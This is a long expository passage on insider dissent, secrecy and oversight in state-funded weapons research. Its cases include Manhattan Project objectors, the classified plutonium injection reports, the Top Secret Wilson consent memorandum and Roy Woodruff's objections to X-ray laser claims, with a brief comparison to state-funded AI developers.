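# Dissent and oversight inside military- and state-funded research

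## State sponsorship and the ways an insider can object

In military- and state-funded research, insiders dissent when they object to how their own programme treats the people it experiments on, what its managers claim for it, or the purpose it serves. An insider is anyone who works on or advises a programme and so knows things the public does not. Oversight is the checking of a programme by people who do not carry it out, such as ethics committees, inspectors general and legislators. It often depends on dissent, because much of this research is secret or hard for outsiders to follow, and an overseer may hear of a problem only if an insider reports it.

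A sponsor, or patron, is the ministry, armed service or agency that pays for research and sets its purpose. State sponsorship on its present scale goes back to the Second World War, when the United States government set up laboratories such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge to build the atomic bomb. The funding continued after 1945. *Scientists who Collaborate with the Military*, the historian Hamblin's review of Sarah Bridger's book *Scientists at War*, describes how science flourished under its military patrons while Albert Einstein warned that the country was heading towards militarism.

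### Four arrangements

What an insider can achieve depends a good deal on who employs the scientists and who can stop the work.

Scientists in a government's own laboratory are civil servants or serving officers. Their employer is also the sponsor, so the power to stop the work lies in the chain of command that ordered it. An objector who appeals above a supervisor reaches another employee of the sponsor.

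A contractor-run laboratory is funded mainly by the government but managed by a university, a non-profit body or a company. The American version is the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), described in Gallo's (2026) Congressional Research Service report, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The government usually supplies the buildings as well as most of the money. The contractor employs the staff, who therefore fall outside many federal rules on pay and hiring. Twelve agencies sponsored 41 of these centres in February 2026, sixteen of them under the Department of Energy and ten under the Department of Defense. The contractor's managers can halt an experiment, but the sponsor has more power, because the contract comes up for review at least every five years and, at Defense Department centres, the sponsoring office must approve all work before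 it goes on contract. Even with these reviews, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under one contract since 1964.

Under a grant, a university employs the scientist, and the agency pays for a project that the scientist has usually proposed. The agency can cut off the money, the university can forbid the work, and a tenured professor can let the grant lapse without losing their job. But university affiliation does not guarantee this independence. By the late 1960s, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory drew 98 percent of its funding from the Defense Department. Universities also house fifteen university-affiliated research centers, which have standing ties to a military sponsor. Gallo reports that their federal funding in fiscal year 2023 ranged from $355,000 to $963 million.

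Under a commercial contract the state is a customer. The company employs the staff, its executives can refuse the business, and the state can cancel the order. Cancelling may not end the work, since the company can sell the same product to someone else.

Managers with the power to stop work may not use it, because the cost of a shutdown gives them a reason to hope that a complaint is minor. Los Alamos closed for seven months in 2004 after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student, and the closure cost $370 million.

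### What insiders object to

Some objections concern harm to research subjects. Others concern false claims about results, such as a test report that leaves out the failures or a promise to the sponsor that the engineers know they cannot keep. An insider may also object to the sponsor's intended use of the results, even while accepting how colleagues do the work and report it.

The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1980s plan to shield American cities from nuclear missiles, drew several kinds of objection. Hamblin mentions doubts about whether the system could work as advertised, a treaty that forbade such defences, and the fear that making nuclear war survivable would undermine deterrence and so make war more likely. An engineer with proof that a colleague had faked a test would have found an abuse, whatever the merits of missile defence. The treaty objection was legal, while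 the deterrence objection was a disagreement with an elected government over strategy, which technical expertise does not settle.

Objections to how research is used are often disputes about lawful policy, with no abuse to report. The whistleblower provisions in the United States Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* do not cover communications about policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretion, unless the employee reasonably believes that the information shows a breach of law, an abuse of authority, gross mismanagement, gross waste of money, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could come to the same conclusion.

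If a use of the research is unlawful, an insider's objection to it is more than a policy dispute. Cases are harder when the conduct is lawful but the insider thinks it plainly immoral, because the statute does not cover immorality as such. Research on human beings was in roughly this position for a long time.

### Informed consent and the Nuremberg Code

Informed consent is a research subject's free agreement to take part, given with knowledge of the purpose and risks. The MIT Press Reader dates its formal codification to only about eighty years ago, after the Nuremberg trials. In one of those trials, American judges tried 23 Nazi doctors and officials for experiments on people in concentration camps. The trial lasted from 9 December 1946 to 20 August 1947 and ended in sixteen convictions and seven acquittals, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuremberg Code Establishes the Principle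 of Informed Consent*. The judgment included ten principles for permissible experiments, which became the Nuremberg Code.

*The Nuremberg Code* calls the voluntary consent of the subject "absolutely essential" and sets conditions for it. The subject must have the legal capacity to consent, must be free of force, fraud, deceit, duress and every other form of constraint, and must understand enough to decide. The researcher therefore has to explain the experiment's nature, duration, purpose and method. Military research makes these conditions hard to meet. A soldier whose commanding officer asks for volunteers may not feel free to refuse, and a researcher cannot explain the purpose of a secret experiment to someone who is not cleared to know it.

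The American government did not hold its own researchers to the standard it applied to the doctors it prosecuted. Moreno (2015), in *How national security gave birth to bioethics*, points out that while the judges were hearing the case, American government doctors in Guatemala were deliberately exposing prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients to syphilis and other venereal diseases. The rules that American agencies had at the time also became hard to trace, and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which began work in 1994, had to reconstruct those of the 1940s and 1950s.

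### Voice, exit and whistleblowing

A dissatisfied member of an organisation can object from within or leave. The usual names for these options, voice and exit, come from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman looked back on his theory and wrote that he had assumed exit generally required no sacrifice, except where loyalty was present, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money. That view of exit fits a customer changing brands much better than it fits a weapons physicist, if the state is the only buyer of his skills.

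An insider can also object by resigning. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist of the atomic-bomb generation who had advised Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy, tried for years to advance disarmament from inside the government. He gave up his advisory role after failing to persuade the government not to escalate the war in Vietnam. Hamblin writes that this surprised his colleagues because they presumed that their duty was to advise, not to publicise dissent. His resignation was not whistleblowing, since he was opposing a publicly known policy and had no hidden wrongdoing to disclose.

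Whistleblowing is a particular kind of voice. In the definition most scholars use, from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence*, a present or former member of an organisation discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to someone, inside or outside the organisation, who may be able to act. The whistleblower lacks the authority to end the practice alone. Near and Miceli treat attempts to change actions within the organisation's legitimate authority as another form of dissent. They acknowledge that illegitimacy is subjective, so people can honestly disagree about who counts as a whistleblower. Their definition also covers immoral practices, which the American statute does not, so a scientist can meet it and still have no legal protection.

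Retaliation means harming someone for reporting a problem, for example by dismissing them, demoting them or revoking their clearance. Even people whose job is to report problems can face it. Near and Miceli cite a Defense Department auditor who said he was involuntarily transferred after reporting a contractor's prices for aircraft parts.

### Classification and security clearance

Classification is the legal marking of information as secret, with penalties for disclosing it. A security clearance is the government's permission to see classified information, and the government can withdraw it. Secret programmes also use compartmentalisation, which limits even cleared workers to the information their own tasks require. These controls give the sponsor power over people it does not employ. A contractor's engineer who loses her clearance may be unable to do her job, even if the contractor wants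 to keep her.

Classification also limits whom an insider may lawfully complain to. The United States Code protects a covered federal employee who discloses evidence of wrongdoing to anyone, including a newspaper, unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy. If an executive order requires secrecy, the employee has to use official channels: the agency's inspector general, another official designated by the agency's head, or the Special Counsel, whose office investigates reprisals against civil servants. The employee may also go to Congress, but may disclose classified material there only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources and methods.

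These channels are for reporting evidence of wrongdoing. An insider who thinks a secret programme is lawful but wrong is in a weaker position, because the statute does not protect that objection and the insider cannot argue it publicly without disclosing the secret.

### Internal and external oversight

Internal oversight comes from within the sponsor or the organisation that does the work. Agency employees supervise the daily operations of every Department of Energy FFRDC, for example, from a field office beside it. External oversight comes from legislatures, courts and independent auditors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2022 that the office in charge of the Pentagon's FFRDC programme had no yearly access to information on the centres' performance.

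Both examples are about management, and so is most of the criticism that Gallo collects, which covers costs, lost hard drives, duplicated projects and injured workers. Some of the criticism is that there is too much oversight. Three think tanks complained in 2013 that the Energy Department had hundreds of site-office staff regulating research "by proxy". Even in a laboratory with that much supervision, an insider with a moral objection may find that no supervisor has the job of hearing it.

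### State-funded AI developers

A state-funded AI developer is a government laboratory, a state-backed firm or a private company that builds AI with government money or under government contract. This broad definition fits a national laboratory best. Federal money covered $31.3 billion of the $31.8 billion that federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) spent on research and development in fiscal year 2025, or more than 98 percent, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. In its 1967 criteria, the government had asked for 70 percent. A laboratory of this kind gets its purpose from its sponsor and could hardly continue without that sponsor.

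A company that sells mostly to private customers would fail the 1967 test by a wide margin. Its executives and investors decide what it builds, and losing a government contract costs it only part of its income. The state sponsors only part of its work, but that distinction may not mean much to the employees who do that part. If they need clearances and may not discuss what they see, their position is closer to that of a national laboratory's staff than to that of colleagues on the commercial product.

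### The cases that never came out

Insiders who see something wrong and say nothing leave few records, and historians learn of them, if at all, from interviews decades later. Near and Miceli divide whistleblowing into four decisions. The observer decides whether the practice is wrong and whether to report it, and the organisation then decides whether to stop it and whether to punish the person who reported it. Many observers who think a practice is wrong never report it. Among those who do, people who complain outside the organisation are much easier to study, and they were the subject of most of the case studies available to Near and Miceli in 1985.

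The famous cases leave out abuses in programmes that stayed secret, so abuse looks rarer than it was. They also leave out complaints that a sensible manager accepted and dealt with quietly, which makes objecting look more futile and more dangerous than it was. Nobody can work out from these cases how often insiders kept quiet, or how likely an objector was to suffer for speaking up.

Surveys can reach some of the people who saw wrongdoing but did not report it. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) used questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations. People who had observed apparent wrongdoing were more likely to report it if the evidence was convincing and the wrong serious. In a 1981 survey of federal employees that Near and Miceli cite, about 80 percent of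 respondents ranked the prospect of achieving something among the two most important motives for reporting, and about 40 percent named protection from retaliation. Recorded cases therefore probably lean towards serious wrongs, good evidence and workplaces where someone expected reporting to achieve something. Questionnaires still miss wrongdoing that employees do not recognise, since someone who has come to regard a practice as normal will honestly answer that there was nothing to report.

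## How secrecy stops objections from forming and from spreading

An insider's objection can change a programme only if the insider knows enough to see a problem, can find colleagues who agree, and can reach someone with the power to act. Secrecy can block all three. In the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War, it kept workers ignorant and stopped those who did know from organising. The project's doctors injected plutonium into hospital patients, and the government's handling of the reports on the injections shows how secrecy can hide a known wrong from courts, legislators and the victims.

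### What the workers knew

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, made compartmentalisation, or "need to know", its basic rule. Most of the people who ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know they were making material for a bomb. Even the word "plutonium" was secret, and workers used code words such as "product" instead, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report*. A technician who does not know what the product is cannot ask whether it is poisonous or whether anyone should use it to bomb a city.

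After the war, access to classified information still depended on a "need to know." President Clinton's 1995 executive order on classification, which the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments cites, required a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need for the information. Staff on classified AI contracts work under similar conditions.

Ignorance explains much less of the lack of objections at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, because the scientists there knew what they were building. They also knew that Germany was close to defeat and that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. Yet few of them asked whether they should carry on, according to an article in CERN Courier. They were in a hurry, and the physicist Richard Feynman told the BBC shortly before his death that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined.

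Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and he left at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up the attempt. In a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project", Rotblat recalled that security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to take the secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that most of it was false and they let him go, but his superior asked him not to tell anyone there why he was leaving. The two men agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland.

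In Hirschman's terms, Rotblat could exit only if he gave up voice. His colleagues thought he was going home for family reasons. Knowing his real reasons probably would not have swayed many of them, since most of what had changed his mind was common knowledge. But it would have shown any who had private doubts that they were not alone.

### Objectors at Chicago

The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, which worked on producing plutonium, had finished its main wartime tasks by the spring of 1945. Its scientists knew about the bomb and now had time to think about it. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton, who oversaw the laboratory, reported this to Chicago. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had fled Germany,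 then formed a committee of scientists. By 11 June it had finished a memorandum opposing the Interim Committee's conclusion, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the memorandum. He and his colleagues thought other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years. Their main concern was that a surprise attack on an already defeated Japan could make an arms race with the Soviet Union impossible to prevent (*Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016). They favoured showing the weapon to the world on uninhabited land first.

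The government's scientific advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, did consider whether a demonstration could replace an attack. They answered that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" (reprinted in Ptak 2008). They had wider access than Franck's group, and they may have been right. The public heard neither side until much later. The Franck Report was published on 1 May 1946, almost nine months after Hiroshima.

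By his own account, Leo Szilard, the laboratory's chief physicist, guessed that the first test was near when the project suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos. He no longer expected to dissuade the government, but he thought that scientists should put their moral objections on record, so in early July he began collecting signatures for a petition.

In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and 69 co-signers began by pointing out that the American people did not know of discoveries that might soon affect them. They conceded that atomic attacks might be an effective way to fight, but asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. The signers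 included an assistant director of the laboratory and the physicist Eugene Wigner, along with research assistants and a technician.

The petition was dated 17 July, the day after the first test. Compton forwarded it to the Army in the last week of July. Groves held it until 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and then sent it to the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. A copy survives in the files of two of Stimson's aides. According to WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, Groves arranged for the petition to be secret and made sure that Truman did not see it.

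Officials kept track of the signers afterwards. The National Archives hold two undated lists, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, on which someone marked each signer "Important" or "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' contents alongside Szilard's text, infers that officials drew up the lists to retaliate. The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Thousands of people left the project after the war, and the departure dates do not show that officials forced anyone out.

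### The Chicago poll

In the same month, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, to find out what the scientists thought. Daniels (1945) described the procedure in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*. He personally gave eight section chiefs extracts from Compton's letter, each copy marked "Secret", and the chiefs showed the questions individually to some members of their groups. Each voter put a number in an envelope. Daniels then collected every copy, and none survived.

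Voters had to choose which of five procedures came closest to their view of how to use "any new weapons that may develop" in the Japanese war (wording reproduced in *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*, Foreign Policy In Focus). The question did not mention an atomic bomb.

| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapons in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
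| Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapons' power publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

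About 250 scientists received the question, by Ptak's account, and 150 answered. People have since read the result in opposite ways. The first three procedures, which all eventually allow full military use, together drew 87 percent of the vote, but 85 percent of the voters chose something other than immediate full use. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was the vaguest. It could have meant bombing an empty bay or a naval base with thousands of men in it, and the voters may not have agreed on which they were endorsing.

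Only 19 people in the poll opposed any military use in that war, but the results suggest that the petition's central request, a chance for Japan to surrender first, had much wider support than 70 signatures would indicate. A secret ballot is a sensible way to get honest answers from people who work for the Army, but the procedure did not include telling voters the result. Daniels reported it to Compton, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published it in 1948. A chemist who hesitated to sign Szilard's petition in July 1945 had no dependable way of knowing that most of those polled wanted something close to its central request.

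### The plutonium injections

The injections began because project workers were handling plutonium, a new radioactive metal, and their doctors wanted to estimate from a worker's excreta how much of it remained in the body. For that they needed people who had received a known dose. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected plutonium into 18 patients at hospitals in Oak Ridge, Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The first was Ebb Cade, a construction worker hospitalized in Oak Ridge after a road accident. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments later traced an April 1945 letter in which Wright Langham of the Los Alamos health division wrote to the project's medical office about "the 49 experiment", using another code for plutonium.

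Nobody expected the injections to help the patients. One of the Chicago doctors claimed in 1974 that the patients there had given some form of oral consent, but no document from the time recorded what anyone had told them.

On 1 January 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over from the Army. *The AEC's Reaction*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, documents much of what AEC officials did next. A few weeks before the takeover, Hymer Friedell, formerly the project's deputy medical director, had recommended declassifying a report on two of the Chicago patients because he thought it revealed nothing that the declassification guide did not already allow. On 28 February an AEC declassification officer disagreed. The report described injecting people with plutonium, named the places and gave autopsy findings, all in a "coldly scientific manner"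 that the officer expected the public to react to badly. The officer also wrote that, unless the right legal papers existed, the experimenters and the government were open to a "devastating lawsuit". The AEC restricted the report again on 31 March.

This soon became general policy. On 17 April Colonel O. G. Haywood instructed the AEC's declassification staff to mark as "secret" any documents on human experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) printed the memo when it came to light 47 years later.

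Some insiders challenged the secrecy. In July 1947 Hoylande Young, the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, asked whether the AEC could release the Chicago report and another on a patient in California. She passed on the view of the directors of Argonne's biology and health divisions that release would not harm the national interest. J. J. Nickson, who had co-written the Chicago report, held this view. The AEC still refused, because the patients had not received the plutonium as treatment.

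Young and Nickson had both signed Szilard's petition two years earlier, which opposed bombing Japan without giving it a chance to surrender. Insiders can be both collaborators and objectors, as Nickson was when he helped to write up an experiment on patients who could not benefit from it and then favoured making it public.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that in April 1949 AEC insurance and public-relations staff were still reviewing medical reports before release. In February 1948 the Insurance Branch conceded that it could not predict real damage from one report, but thought the report "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees. Harold Hodge, a pharmacologist at Rochester, complained that the only thing in a chapter under review that could count as human experimentation was the measurement of a man's height.

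In 1950 Langham and the Rochester doctors set out to write a full account of the injections. The AEC approved it for limited circulation as a confidential document, and the public could not get it until 1971, although widely used plutonium safety procedures relied on its data. By then many people had known about the experiments, among them doctors, laboratory directors, declassification officers and insurance staff. They could write to one another, and several did, but they could not lawfully show the reports to a patient's family or a lawyer. Without the reports, nobody outside had a case to bring.

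### Consent rules that few could read

While AEC officials were hiding experiments done without recorded consent, they were writing rules to require consent. In April 1947 Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, set two conditions for experiments on patients. There had to be some expectation that the procedure might help the patient, and at least two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient understood the explanation and was willing. In November he asked for the patient's "informed consent in writing".

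The AEC also used these conditions to decide which older secret experiments to declassify. The seventeen plutonium injections that preceded the letters met neither condition, so they stayed secret. A standard for protecting patients thus became a reason to hide what doctors had done to earlier patients. The AEC also circulated the rules very little among its own researchers, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report*. Doctors who had never seen the rules could hardly object that a colleague was breaking them.

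The Defense Department went further and classified the rules themselves. In October 1952 Stephen Jackson, counsel to the department's medical policy council, recommended that it adopt the Nuremberg Code for research on people. Anna Rosenberg, an assistant secretary of defense, asked for written, witnessed consent. Officials held the draft until the Eisenhower administration took office, and Charles Wilson, the new Secretary of Defense (not the AEC's Wilson), signed it on 26 February 1953. The Department of Defense's *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records* (1997) reprints the text and traces its distribution through each service.

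On paper, the Wilson memorandum was stricter than the Nuremberg Code. It required signed, witnessed consent and banned experiments on prisoners of war. The Code barred experiments likely to kill or disable subjects, except perhaps when the experimenting doctors were also subjects, and Wilson dropped that exception. The secretary of the service concerned had to give written approval for each experiment and its leader, and inform the Secretary of Defense. The policy covered only research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare.

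The document was classified Top Secret. Wilson addressed it to the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force and sent copies to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the department's Research and Development Board. The next day Astrid Kraus, the board's director of administration, asked permission to copy it for five of the board's committees whose work it directly concerned. The Secretary's office refused.

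How far the policy spread after that depended on the service. The Army did the most to distribute it. Its research, chemical and medical chiefs had the policy by 30 March, and a 12 May memo by a Chemical Corps biochemist indicates that it had reached working researchers. The Secretary of the Army asked for a review of the classification so that more people could read it. Even so, in 1954 the Army Surgeon General treated the policy as a "non-mandatory guide" for contract research. In the Air Force it reached the inspector general and several senior staff offices by 10 March, but there is no record of it going further. Searchers in the 1990s found no sign that the Navy had passed it below its Secretary, although the Navy already had its own rules requiring volunteers and the Secretary's approval. Staff of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which handled nuclear weapons matters for the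 services, knew by November 1953 that some policy existed, but nothing shows that anyone formally sent it to them.

The Army's own version, issued in June 1953, did not specify which experiments needed the Secretary's approval. According to *Veterans at Risk* (1993), the National Academies' study of mustard-gas testing, later investigators called this a "loophole" that allowed "selective compliance". Publishing the rule might not have closed the gap, but it would have let a soldier, a chaplain or a family doctor point it out. The government declassified the Wilson memorandum on 22 August 1975, more than 22 years after Wilson signed it.

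Some human subjects of chemical and biological weapons research had also taken secrecy oaths. As late as January 2011, the Deputy Secretary of Defense sent the armed services a memorandum about these oaths, the Department of Defense's *Release from "Secrecy Oaths" Under Chemical and Biological Weapons Human Subject Research* (2011).

### The Advisory Committee's search

The public learned about the radiation experiments slowly. Representative Edward Markey published a report on them in 1986, but few people noticed. In November 1993, Eileen Welsome of the Albuquerque Tribune wrote a series about the plutonium patients. Soon afterwards, Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, acknowledged that the government might have used people in radiation research. President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments on 15 January 1994.

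Thirteen of the fourteen members of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments were specialists in fields such as medicine, ethics, history and law, and the other represented the general public. Clinton ordered federal agencies to give the committee anything relevant, secret or not. Its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* describes a search through hundreds of thousands of documents, many in collections with no obvious link to the subject. The members held sixteen public meetings, heard more than 200 witnesses, and interviewed eminent physicians about how they had treated research subjects in the 1940s and 1950s. In the National Association of Science Writers' *White House Report Survives Release Without An Embargo*, a staff member said that openness sometimes led to misleading press stories about raw data but also brought in far more comments on the draft chapters.

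The Committee identified nearly 4,000 experiments that the federal government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. For most, it found only fragmentary records, usually without the subjects' names or doses, and some important collections had disappeared. It therefore studied eight kinds of case in depth, including the plutonium injections, research on prisoners, and total-body irradiation of patients, of which the University of Cincinnati study is the best-known example.

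Most of the 4,000 radiation experiments used small amounts of radioactive tracer and probably did no physical harm. Most were also not secret. From about 1950 the government very rarely classified the existence of a radiation experiment on people, and in 1955 the AEC's medical advisers reported that less than 5 percent of its medical programme was classified. Secrecy therefore cannot explain why so few people objected to most of this research. The Committee found that doctors of the period commonly used patients as subjects without telling them, and they did so in hospitals where many colleagues could see what was going on.

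Where officials did keep secrets, the Committee found that they did so for reasons well beyond national defence. They feared embarrassment and lawsuits, and they worried that the public might misunderstand the risks and turn against programmes they thought essential. AEC officials said publicly that only national security justified secrecy, but privately cited public relations and legal liability. Some officials lied. The AEC denied sponsoring human experiments while one of its divisions advertised their success, and researchers used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants. In a few cases, secrecy deprived subjects and their families of the chance to seek redress.

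Secrecy also weakened oversight. In late 1993, Congress's auditors could list only thirteen occasions when the government had deliberately released radiation into the environment for research. Later searches raised the number to several hundred. The Committee judged that the distrust this caused had probably done more harm than the radiation.

### How far military need justified it

The Manhattan Project is the best case for secrecy. The United States was at war, Soviet agents such as Klaus Fuchs were inside the project, and compartmentalisation limited what any one spy could learn. These were good enough reasons not to tell plant workers what their work was for, and to forbid Franck or Szilard to publish before August 1945. The Committee also accepted that some secrecy was merited in many of the cases it studied.

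Military need does not justify keeping the petition from Truman. He already knew about the bomb, so showing him a classified petition would not have revealed any secrets. Groves could have replied that in wartime a government does not let laboratory staff choose its targets, and that senior scientists had already considered a demonstration. This may be a good answer, but it is about who should decide, not about security. The restriction on Rotblat is harder to judge. Officials had grounds for not wanting him to repeat the intelligence he had heard about Germany's programme, but the cover story also hid his moral reasons for leaving, which were not intelligence.

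Secrecy barred doctors from naming plutonium to a patient in April 1945, but they could have said that they wanted to inject a radioactive substance that would do the patient no good and might do harm. According to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), the Committee likewise concluded that defence considerations did not seem to have prevented the basic elements of voluntary consent in the experiments closest to national security. The injections continued after Hiroshima, when secrecy was no longer a reason to withhold plutonium's name.

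The 1947 decisions to withhold the reports are even harder to defend, because the officials who made them recorded their reasons, which were fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments allowed that some officials may have sincerely believed bad publicity could endanger the weapons programme and therefore the country. But that reasoning would give the government a stronger claim to secrecy the worse it behaved. Friedell and the Argonne directors, who knew the science, also saw no danger in releasing the reports.

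The secrecy of the Wilson memorandum is the hardest to defend. The Department of Defense later explained that a Top Secret marking was normal for papers involving weapons of mass destruction, and a foreign reader would have learned from this one that the Pentagon meant to use volunteers in research on such weapons. The department could have published the rules without stating their purpose. The Army came close to doing so in 1962, when it put the same policy into a formal regulation covering all research except clinical studies.

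Information that was classified for good reason can stay secret after the reason has passed. In November 1945 a committee under the chemist Richard Tolman advised Groves that disclosure was in the nation's long-run interest, and by the long run it meant years, not decades. In practice, information that began as secret often stayed secret. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that the officials who classified it often gave too little thought to how likely it was to stop being sensitive.

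In 1995 the Advisory Committee found that secret research on people was still legal, and that agencies could waive consent under some conditions. It did not propose ending such research, but it recommended that agencies lose the power to waive consent in classified work, and that every classified experiment on people first be approved by an independent panel of outside experts and citizens, all with security clearances. An insider on a secret project could then have lawfully taken objections to someone outside the sponsor.

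## How dependence on the sponsor makes objecting costly

An insider who sees a problem and knows whom to tell may still keep quiet for fear of the consequences. In military research, one government department may pay the insider's salary, own the laboratory, control the insider's security clearance and be almost the only employer for someone with those skills. Staff know this even if no official threatens them.

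### What the sponsor controls

The University of California ran the nuclear weapons laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos under contract and employed their 16,000 staff. A committee of the university's professors found in the University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the Special Committee of the Academic Senate* (1989) that the Department of Energy made many of the decisions an employer would normally make. The department had to approve the salary of anyone earning $60,000 or more, apart from a few dozen executives. The university spent a great deal of time negotiating over these salaries, which covered about 3,500 people. The department also had to approve paid leave. The Energy and Defense Departments set the laboratories' priorities and basic job assignments, and nobody had tenure.

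Scientists working on the X-ray laser, a proposed anti-missile weapon, could not turn to another funder the way a university physicist can, because each full test needed an underground nuclear explosion and only the government could set one off. The results were also secret, so a scientist who lost access to them could not continue the work elsewhere.

Secrecy also makes it hard to build a reputation that an outside employer can judge. *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (Vogel, 2021) describes this problem among microbiologists who worked on biological weapons for the American military. Secrecy cut them off from the professional rewards of publishing.

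Many of the weapons laboratories' staff were content. Everyone who asked to speak to the professors' committee favoured university management and thought they had academic freedom within the limits of the laboratories' mission. But anyone who feared the consequences of complaining may not have asked to speak.

### Why losing a clearance is worse than losing a job

Livermore and Los Alamos were the only American laboratories that designed nuclear warheads, and both required a clearance. A designer who lost a job at one could apply to the other, but a designer who lost a clearance could work at neither. Such a person also could not consult their own secret reports or describe them to a new employer. Clearances took about a year to obtain in the 1980s, and few employers would wait that long for someone the government had already judged a risk. A private company can also make leaving expensive,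 as some AI companies have done with equity and non-disclosure agreements, but it usually cannot shut a former engineer out of the whole field.

The Atomic Energy Commission ended J. Robert Oppenheimer's career as a government adviser in 1954 by withdrawing his clearance. Aldric Saucier, a scientist on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), also lost his. In October 1986 he wrote to the programme's director to complain of mismanagement and wasteful research spending. His superiors had demoted him by 1987, and he later lost his job and clearance. The sequence alone does not prove that the letter was the reason, but it would have made a colleague with a similar complaint hesitate.

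### Roy Woodruff and the X-ray laser

The X-ray laser, one of SDI's most ambitious ideas, would use a nuclear explosion in space to power beams of X-rays that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Livermore called its first design Excalibur. Roy Woodruff, the associate director in charge of the work, came to believe that two colleagues, Edward Teller and Teller's protégé Lowell Wood, were overselling the laser to the government. Teller had helped to found the laboratory and had led the development of the hydrogen bomb.

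*Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, reconstructs the dispute. On 22 December 1983, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Six days later Woodruff drafted a correction. In it he called the agreement "qualitative", meaning that the results were not as close to the predictions, and explained that the laboratory still had to do critical experiments before anyone could tell whether a weapon was feasible. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, said he preferred that Woodruff not send it, reasoning that Keyworth was a physicist who knew the programme and knew Teller as a "technical optimist".

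In letters a year later, Teller made much larger claims. He described Super-Excalibur, a far brighter laser that was mainly theoretical and that nobody had tried in a nuclear test. He told Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, that a single module the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down every Soviet land-based missile. He told Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, that with moderate support and considerable luck, Super-Excalibur might be achievable in principle within a few years.

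In a draft letter to Nitze, Woodruff called a weapon like the one Teller described "Not impossible, but very unlikely." He added that at current funding the laboratory would not reach even the original Excalibur's brightness that century. Batzel again preferred that he not send the letter. Batzel told GAO that he had no problem with Woodruff's comments on the laser, but that the draft also discussed funding of about $150 million a year, and budget requests were supposed to go through the Energy Department. That was a reasonable objection to the budget figures, but Woodruff could have cut them. Batzel suggested that he see Nitze in person instead. Woodruff talked with Nitze for about two hours in February 1985 but left him nothing in writing. He never wrote to McFarlane because he assumed Batzel would object to that letter too.

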